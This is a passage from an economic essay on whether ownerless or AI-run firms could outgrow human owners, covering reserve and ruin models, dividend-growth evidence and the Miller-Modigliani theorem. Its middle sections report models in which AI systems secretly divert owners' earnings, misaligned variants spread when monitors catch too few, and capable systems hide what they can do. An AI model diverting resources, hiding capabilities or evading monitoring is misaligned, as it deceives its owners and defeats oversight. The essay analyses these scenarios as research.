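where *θ* and −*λ* are the two solutions *z* of the equation ½*sz*² + *mz* − *ρ* = 0. For a firm that earns 10 a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20 and a discount rate of 5 percent, *B* is about 84.

This rule makes failure certain because it caps the reserve. Each time the reserve is at 84, there is some chance, perhaps small, that a run of losses will empty it before it recovers. That chance never shrinks, and the firm faces it again and again. Starting from a full reserve, this firm lasts about 121 years on average.

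A firm that lets its reserve keep growing can escape, because each year of good luck makes ruin less likely. If it withdraws a constant amount *w* each year, and *w* is less than *m*, its chance of never failing is

$$1 - e^{-2(m-w)y/s}$$

The table applies this to the same firm, starting with a reserve of 84.

| Withdrawals | Chance of surviving forever |
|---|---|
| Everything above a reserve of 84 | 0 |
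| 6 a year | 81 percent |
| 4 a year | 92 percent |
| Nothing | 98.5 percent |

A firm can thus pay out 60 percent of its average earnings forever and still have a good chance of never failing. Profit maximizers fail because they pay out every dollar above a fixed ceiling, and a firm can avoid doing that while still paying its owners.

### Reserves are not growth

The survivors in this example hold cash that earns nothing. A firm that never paid out would add about 10 a year to its reserve and have roughly 580 after 50 years, seven times what it started with. The argument about AI firms depends on compound growth, which at 10 percent a year would multiply capital 117-fold over the same period.

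In the general version of the model, a firm with more capital can earn more, but each extra dollar adds less to its yearly earnings than investors could earn in interest elsewhere. Dutta and Radner need diminishing returns of this kind because with constant or increasing returns the highest possible profit would be either infinite or zero. Extra capital therefore helps a firm survive, even though it is a poor investment. The model shows that firms that keep more of their earnings outlast firms that pay out more, but it does not show that they take over the economy.

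The human share also depends on wealth, so a count of surviving firms is the wrong measure for it. New firms enter Dutta and Radner's market all the time. Profit maximizers eventually fail about as fast as they enter, while firms that will never fail accumulate. Suppose ten maximizers enter each year, each with an expected life of 121 years, along with one firm that will never fail. About 1,200 maximizers will be in business at any time, and the permanent firms will need some 1,200 years to match them in number. Even then, the permanent firms may not hold most of the wealth. Dutta and Radner cite a 1992 model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive come to dominate the population, while the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth.

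Investors may fund an entrepreneur who hoards earnings if her firm is productive enough to earn more than the market requires. In Dutta and Radner's example, such an entrepreneur pays her investors the full market return and leaves her own share of the surplus in the firm, which may then survive forever. An AI system running an unusually productive firm could do the same if the law let it keep the founder's share. Humans would then receive an ordinary return on their investment and have no claim to the surplus accumulating in the firm.

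Firms cannot hoard earnings if anyone can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors would never fund an entrepreneur who offered less than the maximum return. Software is easier to copy than a factory, so AI might bring the economy closer to this case, which would favour the owners of capital. However, Dutta and Radner show that any delay in copying allows some hoarding, though a shorter delay allows less.

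### A model in which profit maximizers win

In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) found that selection favours profit maximizers. Each capitalist in their model owns one firm and divides its revenue between her consumption and next year's inputs. There are no shares or loans, so a firm can grow only by retaining earnings. Nothing is random, everyone foresees future prices, and doubling the inputs doubles the output.

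Survival depends on the product *βR*. *R* is what a dollar invested in the firm returns after a year, and *β* is the owner's discount factor, the weight she gives to next year's satisfaction relative to this year's. If one owner's *βR* is below another's by a lasting margin, her share of all retained earnings falls to zero.

Between equally patient owners, the one whose firm earns the higher return wins, as Friedman expected. But a more patient owner can win with a lower return. An owner who earns 10 percent with a discount factor of 0.95 has a *βR* of 1.045. An owner who earns 8 percent with a discount factor of 0.98 has a *βR* of 1.058, and in the long run she crowds the first owner out. As in Becker's model, an ownerless firm that never paid anything out would count as perfectly patient, with a discount factor of 1, so this model of market selection does support Pueyo's argument.

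The two papers seem to contradict each other mainly because they use different definitions of profit. In Blume and Easley's sense, a firm maximizes profit if it gets the most revenue from a given budget for inputs, whatever its owner then does with the money. Such a firm might never pay a dividend. The papers also differ in other assumptions.

| | Maximizers die out (1999) | Maximizers win (2002) |
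|---|---|---|
| Meaning of profit | Present value of payouts | Revenue minus the cost of inputs |
| Risk of ruin | Yes, through random losses | No |
| Return on extra capital | Diminishing | Constant |
| Outside finance | Investors fund new firms | None in the main model |
| Measure of success | Staying in business | Share of all retained earnings |

Neither model closely resembles an automated economy. Constant returns seem the better assumption if machines can build more machines, at least until land or energy runs short. But in an economy without shares or loans, *f* is zero by assumption, the case most favourable to firms that retain their earnings.

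Blume and Easley call the missing capital market a drastic market failure and examine what happens when they add one. If all investors have correct expectations, they never fund a badly run firm, so selection has none to eliminate. Mistaken investors may keep bad firms going for as long as their own money lasts, and that money may even grow. In one case from Blume and Easley's survey, over-optimistic investors push asset prices so high that rational investors choose to consume more now, and the rational investors lose out because they save too little. Once firms can raise money, selection acts on the people or institutions that supply it, and a firm's own retention ratio matters much less.

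Even without a capital market, market selection need not reach a stable outcome. As firms expand, prices change, and this changes how firms rank by profitability. Blume and Easley construct cases in which retained earnings move in cycles or chaotically, and efficient firms can lose ground to inefficient ones.

Actual firms fit the theory loosely. In a 2010 study of Italian and French manufacturers, Giulio Bottazzi, Giovanni Dosi and co-authors found wide and lasting differences in productivity and profitability, but these were only weakly related to how fast the firms grew. This is evidence about *r* in the growth equation and does not test retention directly. Still, if large differences in profitability make so little visible difference to growth, the effect of a gap of a few percentage points in payouts could easily be outweighed by the other things that make firms grow or shrink.

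### Owners who never interfere

The blog essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author describes as very rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, disputes that competition pushes towards AI ownership. The author writes that a human could compete by letting AI systems "make me as much money as possible with 0 oversight." An AI-owned firm would then have no advantage over a human-owned one run by the same AI, since both would make the same decisions at the same speed.

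This seems right, and it exposes a weak step in Pueyo's argument. He infers that because owners are useless, firms without them will win. But an idle owner costs the firm nothing until she takes money out. AI comes to control her capital while she still owns it.

Her consumption still puts her at a disadvantage, as the share equation implies. The essay suggests that people could keep their share of global wealth by handing their goals to an AI and leaving it alone, but that works only if their spending stays small enough relative to their wealth.

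This disadvantage matters only if ownerless capital exists, and the author sees no competitive reason for anyone to create it. People might grant AI systems property out of sympathy. But if AI systems earned wages, those wages might fall to subsistence, because people can quickly build more computers and run more copies. The AI workers would then have little to save.

A reply posted beneath the essay in defence of the paper raises two further doubts about passive ownership. Investors would find it hard to hold a representative slice of an economy that was changing radically, and officials can go on collecting income in the name of someone who has no say over it, as Britain's tax authority does for the king. Another commenter objects that kings lost their powers through revolts and the threat of revolts rather than through a gradual, peaceful decline.

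Another reply is that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with an AI adviser. Being shut out of the best investments would lower ordinary people's returns, but it would not by itself lower the human share of wealth, because the stock they couldn't buy belonged largely to other humans.

The author raises a more troubling counter-case, in which the most productive AI systems divert part of what they earn to goals of their own, and people use them anyway because they still come out ahead of their neighbours. For example, an AI that diverts nothing might earn 10 percent a year, while one that diverts a quarter of its earnings might earn 20 percent, which leaves its owner 15 percent. If every owner chooses the second AI, nobody consumes anything, and the diverted money also earns 20 percent, humans will own only about half of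 all wealth after 16 years. They will also have more than nine times their starting wealth, compared with 4.6 times if they had all used the AI that diverts nothing.

Competition could shrink the human share in this way without anyone deliberately setting up an ownerless firm, but only if the leaky systems were much more productive and their owners couldn't stop the leak. The author finds the scenario coherent but doubts that anything so large would happen. If AI really served its owners, competition would favour the honest systems.

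### Two models of competition between humans and AI

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when such systems would spread. AI variants in his model grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant, one that cares about humans, leaves them a share *x* of its resources, while a misaligned variant leaves them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if

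$$\sigma q < x$$

A smaller human share is easier to protect. Suppose aligned variants leave humans 3 percent. If monitors catch one offender in ten and take half its resources, the expected loss is 5 percent and honesty is the better strategy. If they catch only one in twenty, the expected loss is 2.5 percent and the misaligned variants take over.

If the monitors are drawn from the AI population, they become less reliable as misaligned variants spread. With an initial expected loss of 5 percent, misaligned variants die out when they make up less than 40 percent of the population and take over when they make up more.

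Mohseni assumes that variants grow in proportion to what they keep, which amounts to the growth equation with no outside finance. The model therefore has the advantage of retention built in, and Mohseni uses it to calculate what would offset that advantage. The result is fairly encouraging for shareholders in a working legal system. Mohseni counts any imposed loss as a sanction, so a court order would qualify. If courts returned everything an AI manager had diverted, owners taking 3 percent would need to catch just over 3 percent of offenders. But Mohseni expects detection to get worse as AI becomes more capable, partly because capable systems have reasons to hide what they can do.

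*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, 2026) describes how competition could instead reward AI systems for serving humans. Systems that share an underlying model or infrastructure can all fail at once and may then need humans to restore them. If humans restore the systems that have helped them and neglect the rest, helping humans acts as insurance. It slows growth in normal years but can improve long-run growth by preventing collapse. Merely making humans richer gives a system no such advantage, because rivals that contributed nothing can benefit just as much.

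The model contains no dividends or shares, but firms could face a similar choice. Dutta and Radner's firms fail when losses exhaust their cash and nobody refinances them. If investors preferred to rescue firms that had paid them well, those firms would get outside money when they most needed it, and a firm that retained all its earnings would no longer have a clear advantage.

The advantage in Lo and Zhao's model disappears if humans can't tell helpful AI systems from the others well enough, or if AI systems become good enough at restoring themselves. It can also fade as the AI population outgrows the help that humans can provide. Humans may also stop rewarding helpful systems, because doing so takes individual effort while everyone shares the benefit. And a firm with a large enough reserve would seldom need a rescue.

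## Whether retained profit produces faster growth

Most of the examples so far assume that each additional dollar of retained profit earns the same return as earlier ones. If ownerless firms run short of good investments, their advantage shrinks and may reverse. If humans consume 3 percent of their wealth a year, ownerless firms whose return is 3 percentage points lower than humans' grow no faster than human wealth does.

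The best-known evidence on retention seems, at first sight, to show that it goes with slower growth.

### Payouts and growth in the United States

Around 2000, American companies were paying out less of their earnings than ever before, and some Wall Street strategists took this as a sign of fast growth to come. They could appeal to a standard formula for the expected return *R* on shares:

$$R = \frac{D}{E}\cdot\frac{E}{P} + G$$

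*D/E* is the payout ratio, *E/P* is earnings as a fraction of the share price, and *G* is the expected growth of earnings. If shares cost 15 times earnings and companies cut their payout ratio from 50 to 25 percent, the annual dividend yield falls by 1.7 percentage points. Expected growth then has to rise by 1.7 points to keep the expected return unchanged at that price.

Arnott and Asness (2003), in *Surprise! Higher Dividends = Higher Earnings Growth*, checked this against US stock index data from 1871 to 2001. They compared the payout ratio at each date with the growth of inflation-adjusted earnings per share over the following ten years. Their payout ratio counts dividends only and leaves out buybacks. For 1946 to 2001, the period whose data they trusted most, the line of best fit was

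$$EG_{10} = -11.6\% + 0.25 \times PR$$

where *EG*<sub>10</sub> is yearly earnings growth over the decade and *PR* is the payout ratio. A payout ratio 10 points higher went with earnings growth 2.5 points a year faster, and the payout ratio accounted for 55 percent of the variation in growth. In the data for 1871 to 1945 the slope was only 0.09, but it was still positive. The table sorts the postwar decades into four groups by the payout ratio at the start.

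| Starting payout ratio | Average yearly growth | Worst decade | Best decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −0.4 percent | −3.4 percent | 3.2 percent |
| Second quarter | 1.3 percent | −2.4 percent | 5.7 percent |
| Third quarter | 2.7 percent | −1.1 percent | 6.6 percent |
| Highest quarter | 4.2 percent | 0.6 percent | 11.0 percent |

Even the worst decade after a high payout beat the average decade after a low one.

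Arnott and Asness used monthly data, but neighbouring ten-year periods share nearly all their months, so they concede that they had only slightly more than five independent observations. They corrected for the overlap with a standard method that tends to exaggerate statistical significance when the periods are long relative to the sample. They found a similar result with five-year growth rates, which double the number of separate periods.

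The regression is also limited as evidence about AI firms because it compares the whole market at different dates, while market selection acts between firms at the same date. It also measures an index's earnings per share, which grow more slowly than the total earnings of all companies because an index fund has to sell a little of everything else to buy a large new company that joins the index. And the regression line is not a reliable guide to firms that pay no dividends. At a payout ratio of zero, it implies that earnings fall by 11.6 percent a year, or about 70 percent in a decade. The US market's payout ratio never went below 29 percent between 1962 and 2001.

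### Why growth might follow high payouts

Managers are reluctant to cut dividends, so they may pay out a lot only when they expect earnings to hold up. A high payout ratio would then signal what managers know without causing growth. Nissim and Ziv (2001), in *Dividend Changes and Future Profitability*, found that dividend increases were associated with earnings increases in each of the next two years. *Do dividends convey information about future earnings?* (2020) also concludes that dividend announcements carry information about the lasting level of earnings, though the timing is hard to reconcile with the usual signalling models. But Benartzi, Michaely and Thaler (1997) found that dividend changes did little to predict which companies' earnings would grow faster. If signalling does explain the link between high payouts and growth, that link has no bearing on ownerless firms, because they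 have no shareholders to signal to and their failure to pay dividends would reveal nothing about their prospects.

Arnott and Asness are more drawn to a second explanation, that managers waste spare cash on building empires, in line with Michael Jensen's theory of free cash flow. They found that between 1947 and 2001, companies retained more of their earnings in years when private investment was a larger share of the US economy (a correlation of 0.66). High investment was also followed by slower growth in earnings and in the economy over the next ten years.

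This evidence is weaker than it sounds. When the two economists put investment and the payout ratio into the same regression, investment lost almost all its power to forecast earnings growth, while the payout ratio kept most of its power. If retained profit led to slow growth because companies invested it badly, one would expect investment to remain a better predictor, although total private investment is a crude measure of what listed companies do with their profits.

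Even a low-return project adds to earnings, so retaining more profit slows growth only if the extra projects lose money or damage the good ones. Suppose a company earns 100 dollars, invests 60 of them at 10 percent, and pays out 40. The next year it earns 106. If it also invests the other 40 at 2 percent, it earns 106.80. Its owners would have done better to take the 40 dollars and invest them elsewhere, but the company has still grown faster. Some empire-building surely does lose money and damage good projects, but it is hard to believe that this alone turned growth of 4.2 percent into a decline of 0.4 percent across the whole market.

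The remaining explanation is that a temporary slump in earnings almost mechanically raises both the payout ratio and the growth that follows, so a high ratio can precede fast growth without causing it. A company that earns 10 dollars a share and pays a dividend of 5 has a payout ratio of 50 percent. If its earnings drop to 6.25 dollars in a bad year and it keeps the dividend at 5, the ratio rises to 80 percent. If earnings are back at 10 dollars a decade later, they have grown by 4.8 percent a year.

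Arnott and Asness tested this by adding direct measures of how depressed earnings were. When they included the previous decade's earnings growth, the postwar slope stayed at 0.25. When they included current earnings relative to their 20-year average, it fell only to 0.24, although the pre-1946 slope fell from 0.09 to 0.05. They also tried three-year average earnings in the payout ratio, the payout ratio from a year earlier, and earnings relative to the size of the economy, and the payout ratio still predicted growth each time.

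These tests rule out simple versions of the mechanical explanation, but not a subtler one. Arnott and Asness more or less admit this when they write that the payout ratio may just be the best available measure of how far earnings are from normal. Managers set dividends according to what they think the company can sustain, so a dividend may be a better guide to normal earnings than a 20-year average, which includes years when the company was much smaller.

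### Evidence from other countries and from single firms

British data help separate these explanations. *Dividends, Earnings, the Payout Ratio and Returns* (ap Gwilym, Seaton and Thomas, 2004) repeated the exercise for UK industrial companies from 1962 to 2001. High payout ratios again came before faster earnings growth, though the link was weaker than in the United States. But they also came before slower dividend growth, and this link was much stronger than the first.

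The contrast, which the three economists call very puzzling, is what one would expect if the payout ratio kept returning to a normal level. Dividends are earnings multiplied by the payout ratio, so when an unusually high ratio falls, earnings must grow faster than dividends. The British ratio ranged from 32 to 87 percent between April 1962 and December 2001, but it began that period at 51.3 percent and ended it at 52.1 percent. If high payouts had made companies more productive, dividends should have grown faster too.

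ap Gwilym and colleagues also found that British shareholders earned higher returns after periods of high retention, which is hard to reconcile with managers wasting the money. The American data showed no clear relationship either way. This part of the evidence is shaky, because another 2004 paper, by McManus and co-authors, found the opposite for British returns, and governments in both countries capped dividends for some of the period.

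In a larger comparison of 11 markets, *International Evidence on the Payout Ratio, Earnings, Dividends, and Returns* (ap Gwilym, Seaton and colleagues, 2006) also found that higher payout ratios led to faster growth in earnings but not in dividends.

The replication most relevant to market selection, Zhou and Ruland's *Dividend Payout and Future Earnings Growth* (2006), compares individual companies. It found that American companies with high payouts tended to have strong earnings growth afterwards, even after controlling for industry, buybacks and the tendency of earnings to return to normal. This counts against the idea that retention alone makes firms grow. But companies choose their payout ratios in light of their prospects, so the comparison can't show how stopping dividends would affect a company's growth.

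### Companies that expand quickly

If rapid expansion leads firms into poor projects, their shareholders should eventually earn low returns. Michael Cooper, Huseyin Gulen and Michael Schill reported in 2008 that US companies whose total assets had grown fastest over a year went on to have unusually low stock returns. In *The Asset Growth Effect in Stock Returns* (2015), they put the gap in returns between slow and fast growers at 20 percent a year over four decades, and found that it lasted up to five years after the assets grew.

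LeCompte, in *Asset Growth and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*, gives figures from an early draft of the 2008 paper. Between 1968 and 2003, companies whose assets grew slowly returned 9.1 percent after adjustment for risk, while those whose assets grew fast returned −10.4 percent. These averages weight all companies equally regardless of size, so they are a poor guide to what happened to total wealth, but the pattern also holds among large companies. Cooper, Gulen and Ion (2018), in *The Use of Asset Growth in Empirical Asset Pricing Models*, found that the pattern persisted in data up to 2016.

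They also warn against treating asset growth as investment. A company that buys a factory with cash has invested without increasing its total assets. One that can't sell its products may pile up inventory, so its assets grow while its business stagnates. Current assets other than cash, such as inventory and unpaid customer bills, usually contributed more to asset growth than plant and equipment did. Fast growers also issued more shares than slow growers, so much of their expansion did not come from retained profit.

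Studies of investment itself find smaller effects. *Investment, financing activities and the predictability of stock returns* reports that Titman, Wei and Xie found that the fifth of companies with the largest increases in capital spending returned 0.127 percent a month less than expected over the next year, or about 1.5 percent a year. If that shortfall carried over to the return on the capital itself, it would offset half the advantage that ownerless firms get from a human consumption rate of 3 percent.

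Evidence from the stock returns of growing companies may not carry over to ownerless firms. Low returns can mean that overexcited investors paid too much for a growing company's shares. The sellers then gain what the buyers lose, and the company's capital is as productive as before. Companies may also invest more when investors are willing to accept low returns, and the new projects then earn less than earlier ones but are still worth doing. An ownerless firm has no shareholders, so its growth depends only on the return on its projects.

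### Evidence in favour of reinvestment

FCLTGlobal is a non-profit that BlackRock, McKinsey and three other organizations founded to promote long-term thinking in business. Its report *Predicting Long-term Success for Corporations and Investors Worldwide* (Mirchandani, Boxer and colleagues, 2019) examined about 2,500 large listed companies around the world. It concluded that paying out too much was the strongest sign of weak performance. Excessive payouts accounted for 23 percent of the variation that the model explained, while investment in plant and equipment, a sign of strength, accounted for 17 percent.

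Their measure of excessive payout is

$$\frac{\text{net share issuance} - \text{dividends} + \text{free cash flow}}{\text{assets}}$$

where net issuance means new shares sold minus buybacks, and a low score means that a company pays out too much. Their measure of performance is the return on invested capital over five years.

Both measures depend on how much money the company makes. Suppose two companies each have assets of 1,000 dollars, pay 60 in dividends, and neither issue nor buy back shares. If one has free cash flow of 80 and the other 20, the first scores 2 percent and the second −4 percent. The second counts as paying out too much, although its dividend is the same. If its cash flow is low because its profit is low, it will also have a poor return on capital. Some of the correlation would therefore appear even if payouts had no effect. Mirchandani and colleagues report similar but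 slightly weaker results for shareholder returns, which makes it less likely that the overlap explains the whole correlation.

The timing is also a problem, because the model matches companies' behaviour to returns over the past five years, and the report then uses the weights to project returns for 2018 to 2022, most of which was still in the future. The report also acknowledges that companies with poor growth prospects may choose to pay out more. So its findings do not show that a company would do better by paying out less.

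*Sweet Spots in the C Suite*, a study by the financial data seller S&P Global, has a more conditional finding, that highly profitable companies with moderate asset growth strongly outperformed. Its explanation is that their managers expand as long as growth is profitable and then return the cash.

### Whether AI-run firms would be different

Human firms struggle to expand quickly partly because they have to recruit and train people, and because a few executives have limited attention. An AI firm might expand by copying its workers and managers onto more computers. Arnott and Asness acknowledge that a single company can grow faster by retaining more profit if its business is "easily scalable." If AI makes many businesses scalable, a century of data on human firms may be of little use for predicting how quickly returns would fall.

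One firm may be able to expand a business in a way that all firms together cannot. If every firm doubles its output, the prices of their products drop, and they all bid for the same land, energy and chips. Returns then fall for human investors as well as for ownerless firms, so crowding need not change either side's share. The human share rises only if ownerless firms invest worse than people do.

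An ownerless firm that has run out of good projects could avoid wasteful expansion fairly easily by buying shares in other companies, which would earn it roughly what human shareholders earn. The old evidence about wasteful expansion would apply only to firms that put all their profit into their own business.

Current spending on AI provides an early, rather indirect test. In an undated article, FCLTGlobal cites a *New York Times* report that companies are spending billions on AI but many have yet to see a material effect on their profits. FCLTGlobal blames impatience and urges companies to reinvest what AI saves them, based partly on its own finding about excessive payouts. Companies that use AI may still earn high returns later, and the companies that supply it may be earning high returns now. But suppliers face the fast depreciation that Albrecht warned about, which leaves them less profit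 to retain.

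## Why owners can be paid even when firms pay no dividends

Even if retaining profit makes an AI firm grow faster, its human shareholders can get cash by selling a few shares each year, which finance textbooks call a homemade dividend. In 1961 the economists Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani proved that, under strict assumptions, this leaves shareholders exactly as well off as a dividend would.

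### The dividend irrelevance theorem

Suppose a firm has 100 shares worth 1 dollar each. Over the year it earns 10 dollars, and it has a new project that costs 10 dollars and is worth 10 dollars.

If the firm retains its earnings to fund the project, it is worth 110 dollars, or 1.10 dollars a share. Shareholders who want 10 dollars to spend can sell one eleventh of their shares, which leaves them with 90.9 percent of the firm. If the firm pays out the 10 dollars, it has to sell 10 new shares at 1 dollar each to fund the same project. The old shareholders then hold 100 of 110 shares, which is again 90.9 percent.

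| | Firm retains the 10 dollars | Firm pays a dividend and sells new shares |
|---|---|---|
| Old shareholders spend 10 dollars | They keep 90.9 percent, worth 100 dollars | They keep 90.9 percent, worth 100 dollars |
| Old shareholders spend nothing | They keep 100 percent, worth 110 dollars | They buy the new shares and keep 100 percent, worth 110 dollars |

The old shareholders' fraction falls when they consume, whatever the firm's payout policy.

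The general proof takes two steps. Let *V* be the firm's value at the start of a year and *V′* its value at the end, after it has paid any dividend *D* and raised any new money *N*. New shareholders pay a fair price, so a part of *V′* worth *N* belongs to them. If investors require a return *ρ*, then

$$V = \frac{D + V' - N}{1+\rho}$$

The firm's cash also has to balance. Its profit *X* and the new money together pay for its investment *I* and the dividend, so *N* = *I* + *D* − *X*. Putting this in place of *N* gives

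$$V = \frac{X - I + V'}{1+\rho}$$

The dividend no longer appears in the equation. Next year's profit and investment determine *V′* in the same way, so later dividends don't matter either. In the example, *X* and *I* are both 10 and *V′* is 110, so at a required return of 10 percent the firm is worth 100 dollars whatever *D* is.

The theorem assumes that investment is fixed. *MM, Coase, and Corporate Finance* (DeAngelo and Karpoff, 2026) lists its other conditions: no taxes, costless trading, prices that reflect everything anyone knows about the firm, and no firm or investor large enough to move those prices. No real market meets them all, but large stock markets come close enough for the theorem to be a useful starting point.

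### Human owners of firms that retain everything

The theorem weakens Pueyo's argument a good deal. Competition might well drive firms' payments to households towards zero, as he expected, but the owners of a firm that pays nothing can still live comfortably by selling shares.

Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, is the usual real example of a company that pays no dividends (O'Reilly, *Dividends*). Microsoft kept large cash reserves for years in case it lost in court. In July 2004, with many of its legal problems settled, it announced plans to distribute $75 billion to shareholders over four years (DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner, *Corporate Payout Policy*, 2008). Shareholders who needed money before then could have sold shares to people willing to wait.

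An owner who sells shares also loses votes, which the theorem does not account for. Suppose a family owns a whole firm and sells 3 percent of its remaining shares each year. After 50 years it has 22 percent of the firm. If the firm has grown by 10 percent a year, this stake is worth about 26 times what the family started with, but the other shareholders can outvote the family. A firm that paid out the same money without issuing shares would be smaller, and the family would still control it. DeAngelo and colleagues note that controlling shareholders may care about the timing of payouts because selling shares would weaken their control.

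Owners may also have to sell their shares for less than they are worth. DeAngelo and Karpoff point out that the theorem generally fails when some investors know more than others, as AI managers and AI-run funds presumably would. But the loss need not be large. A person who consumes 3 percent of her wealth a year, and always sells at 10 percent below true value, has to sell shares worth 3.3 percent of her wealth each year instead of 3 percent.

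### Profit that never leaves the firm

A more serious gap in the theorem is that the cash equation above requires a firm to pay shareholders any money it does not invest. Under that equation, a firm can pay out more than its free cash flow by selling new shares, but it can't pay out less. DeAngelo and DeAngelo (2006), in *The irrelevance of the MM dividend irrelevance theorem*, argue that payout policy looks irrelevant only because Miller and Modigliani's assumptions already force every firm to distribute everything it should.

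Suppose investors require a 10 percent return, and a firm that has run out of good projects generates 10 dollars of free cash flow every year. The firm is worth 100 dollars if it pays out all of that cash. If it pays out only 6 dollars a year and the other 4 never reach anybody outside the firm, its shares are worth 60 dollars. Shareholders cannot recover the missing 40 dollars by selling, because buyers will pay only for the cash they expect to get. DeAngelo and Karpoff point out that borrowing against the shares doesn't recover it either, because a lender will not lend more than the shares are worth.

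Delay alone does no such damage. The firm can keep this year's 10 dollars, invest the money at 10 percent and pay out 11 dollars next year, and its shares are worth just as much. Magni (2009), in *Relevance or irrelevance of retention for dividend policy irrelevance*, uses this to defend Miller and Modigliani. If *a*<sub>t</sub> is free cash flow in year *t* and *d*<sub>t</sub> is the dividend, he shows that payout policy leaves the firm's value unchanged exactly when

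$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{d_t - a_t}{(1+\rho)^t} = 0$$

Shareholders must eventually get back whatever the firm withholds, with interest at the rate they require. On this view, retaining profits is harmless unless managers waste the money.

This is right if the firm liquidates in some year *n*, as Magni assumes. He says that the assumption is not at all restrictive, but the value of shares in an AI firm that otherwise never pays out depends on it. A firm worth 100 dollars that reinvests all its earnings at 10 percent and then liquidates pays 259 dollars after 10 years or about 11,700 after 50. Discounted at 10 percent, either payment is worth 100 dollars today. If the firm never liquidates and never pays in any other way, its shareholders hold a claim to nothing, however large it grows.

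A share's fundamental value is the present value of all the cash it will bring its holders. If a share can never yield cash to anyone, that value is zero. Its price may stay above zero for a while, but only if each buyer expects to find another buyer. Miller and Modigliani claimed that different ways of valuing a share agree. Sethi, writing about gaps in their proof, mentions a footnote in which they concede that this claim does not extend to a legendary company that will never pay anything.

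Berkshire pays no dividends, but its shareholders have a legal claim on what the company owns, and a future board could pay them. Young companies that pay nothing may also pay later. DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Stulz (2004), in *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity*, found that almost no listed US industrial firms pay dividends while they have little or no accumulated profit, and that most do once such profit makes up a large part of their capital. An investor can therefore reasonably buy a share that pays nothing now.

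The same paper estimates that if the 25 largest long-standing dividend payers of 2002 had never paid dividends, they would have held $1.8 trillion in cash, or 51 percent of their assets, instead of the $160 billion they actually held. Human shareholders would still have owned that money on paper, but they would have benefited from it only if they could eventually get it out.

Aivazian and Callen (2023), in *Some Fallacies in Corporate Finance*, reject the DeAngelos' claim. They use the argument, associated with the economist Ronald Coase, that people who can bargain at no cost will not leave a gain unclaimed. Somebody could buy the 60-dollar firm, make it pay out in full, and own something worth 100. DeAngelo and Karpoff accept that this would happen if bargaining cost nothing, but reply that it explains why firms would choose to pay out, whereas under the theorem the choice makes no difference.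 For AI firms, this reply matters less than whether somebody can buy control and whether the law makes the firm obey its new owner, since the bargain depends on both.

### Who buys when all humans sell

A homemade dividend needs a buyer. When one human sells shares to another, the buyer has less to spend by exactly as much as the seller has more, so these sales cancel out for humans as a group. Leaving aside cash that people already hold, what they can buy from firms in a year is

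$$C = W + P + T + S - N$$

- *W* is wages.
- *P* is everything firms pay their human owners and lenders, including dividends, buybacks and interest.
- *T* is tax revenue from firms that governments pass on to people.
- *S* is what ownerless firms pay humans for existing shares.
- *N* is what humans pay firms for new shares.

Homemade dividends work well today because wages and payouts are large. Retired people can sell shares to workers, who buy them with savings from the wages firms pay. Suppose AI ends wages, firms pay nothing out and nobody taxes them. Humans can then consume only if ownerless firms buy their shares and give up goods in exchange. An ownerless firm might sell machines to a human-owned bakery and use the money to buy shares from a pensioner, who spends it on bread. Similarly, countries can pay for imports by selling shares and land to foreigners.

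This has the same effect on the human share of wealth as a payout of equal size. Suppose humans own firms worth 600, ownerless firms hold 400, everyone earns 10 percent, and humans consume 18 over the year.

| | Human-owned firms pay out 18 | Humans sell shares worth 18 to ownerless firms |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the firms humans started with | 642 | 660 |
| Human fraction of those firms | 100 percent | 97.3 percent |
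| Human wealth | 642 | 642 |
| Ownerless wealth | 440 | 440 |
| Human share of all wealth | 59.3 percent | 59.3 percent |

Miller and Modigliani's result carries over to the whole economy, at least while shares sell for what they are worth. Consumption lowers the human share by the same amount in both columns, and the loss stays bounded if people consume a fixed amount however rich they become. But in the second column humans have also transferred 2.7 percent of the votes in their own firms to nonhuman owners. If they do this every year, they will eventually lose control of those firms.

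Whether firms make payouts matters most at the start, when ownerless firms are small. If humans own everything, payouts let them consume for as long as they like and still own everything. Without payouts, wages or taxes, they cannot consume from their capital at all, because there is nobody to sell shares to. Ownerless firms that hold 1 percent of world wealth and earn a 10 percent return make 0.1 percent of world wealth a year, while humans who consume 3 percent of their wealth a year need to sell shares worth about 3 percent of world wealth. Unless the ownerless firms run down their own capital, they cannot pay full price for all the shares humans need to sell until they hold about 23 percent of world wealth.

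If humans had to sell their shares anyway, share prices would collapse. In the extreme case, the ownerless firms would pay about 3 cents on the dollar, buying shares backed by 3 percent of the world's capital with goods worth 0.1 percent of it. Humans would get almost nothing to consume, and the ownerless firms' capital would quadruple within a year. The share equation would greatly understate how fast the human share of wealth falls, because it assumes that humans sell at full value.

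Shareholders would be unlikely to accept this while their votes still count. With shares trading at 3 cents on the dollar, they would gain enormously by electing directors who paid a dividend. So if no firm pays out and humans sell everything cheaply, humans must already have lost the power to make firms pay.

The buyer could also be an AI-run firm with human shareholders. If it pays humans 18 for shares in another company, it has 18 less in cash and 18 more in shares, and humans still own the whole firm. For humans as a group, the purchase works like a buyback.

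### Shares that cannot be sold or enforced

Some shareholders already own shares that pay no dividends and that they cannot sell. This can happen to minority owners of small companies with a handful of shareholders, which rarely pay dividends and often have no market for their shares. If such a company grows by 10 percent a year, a minority owner's wealth on paper doubles about every seven years, but she can spend none of it. Investors in large private companies can face a milder version of this problem when resale of their shares is restricted.

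If most people held shares like these, the human share of wealth measured by legal title would not fall, because human-owned firms would retain all their earnings and keep pace with ownerless ones. But if wealth counts as human only when people benefit from it, the human share would be close to zero until the firms paid out or the owners could sell their shares.

People might also be free to sell their shares but have no court to enforce their rights as shareholders. An ownerless buyer would then have little reason to want the shares, because it could not collect from the firm either. It might still buy them if it could make the firm pay in a way that humans could not, but it would offer a low price because the seller would be in a weak position.

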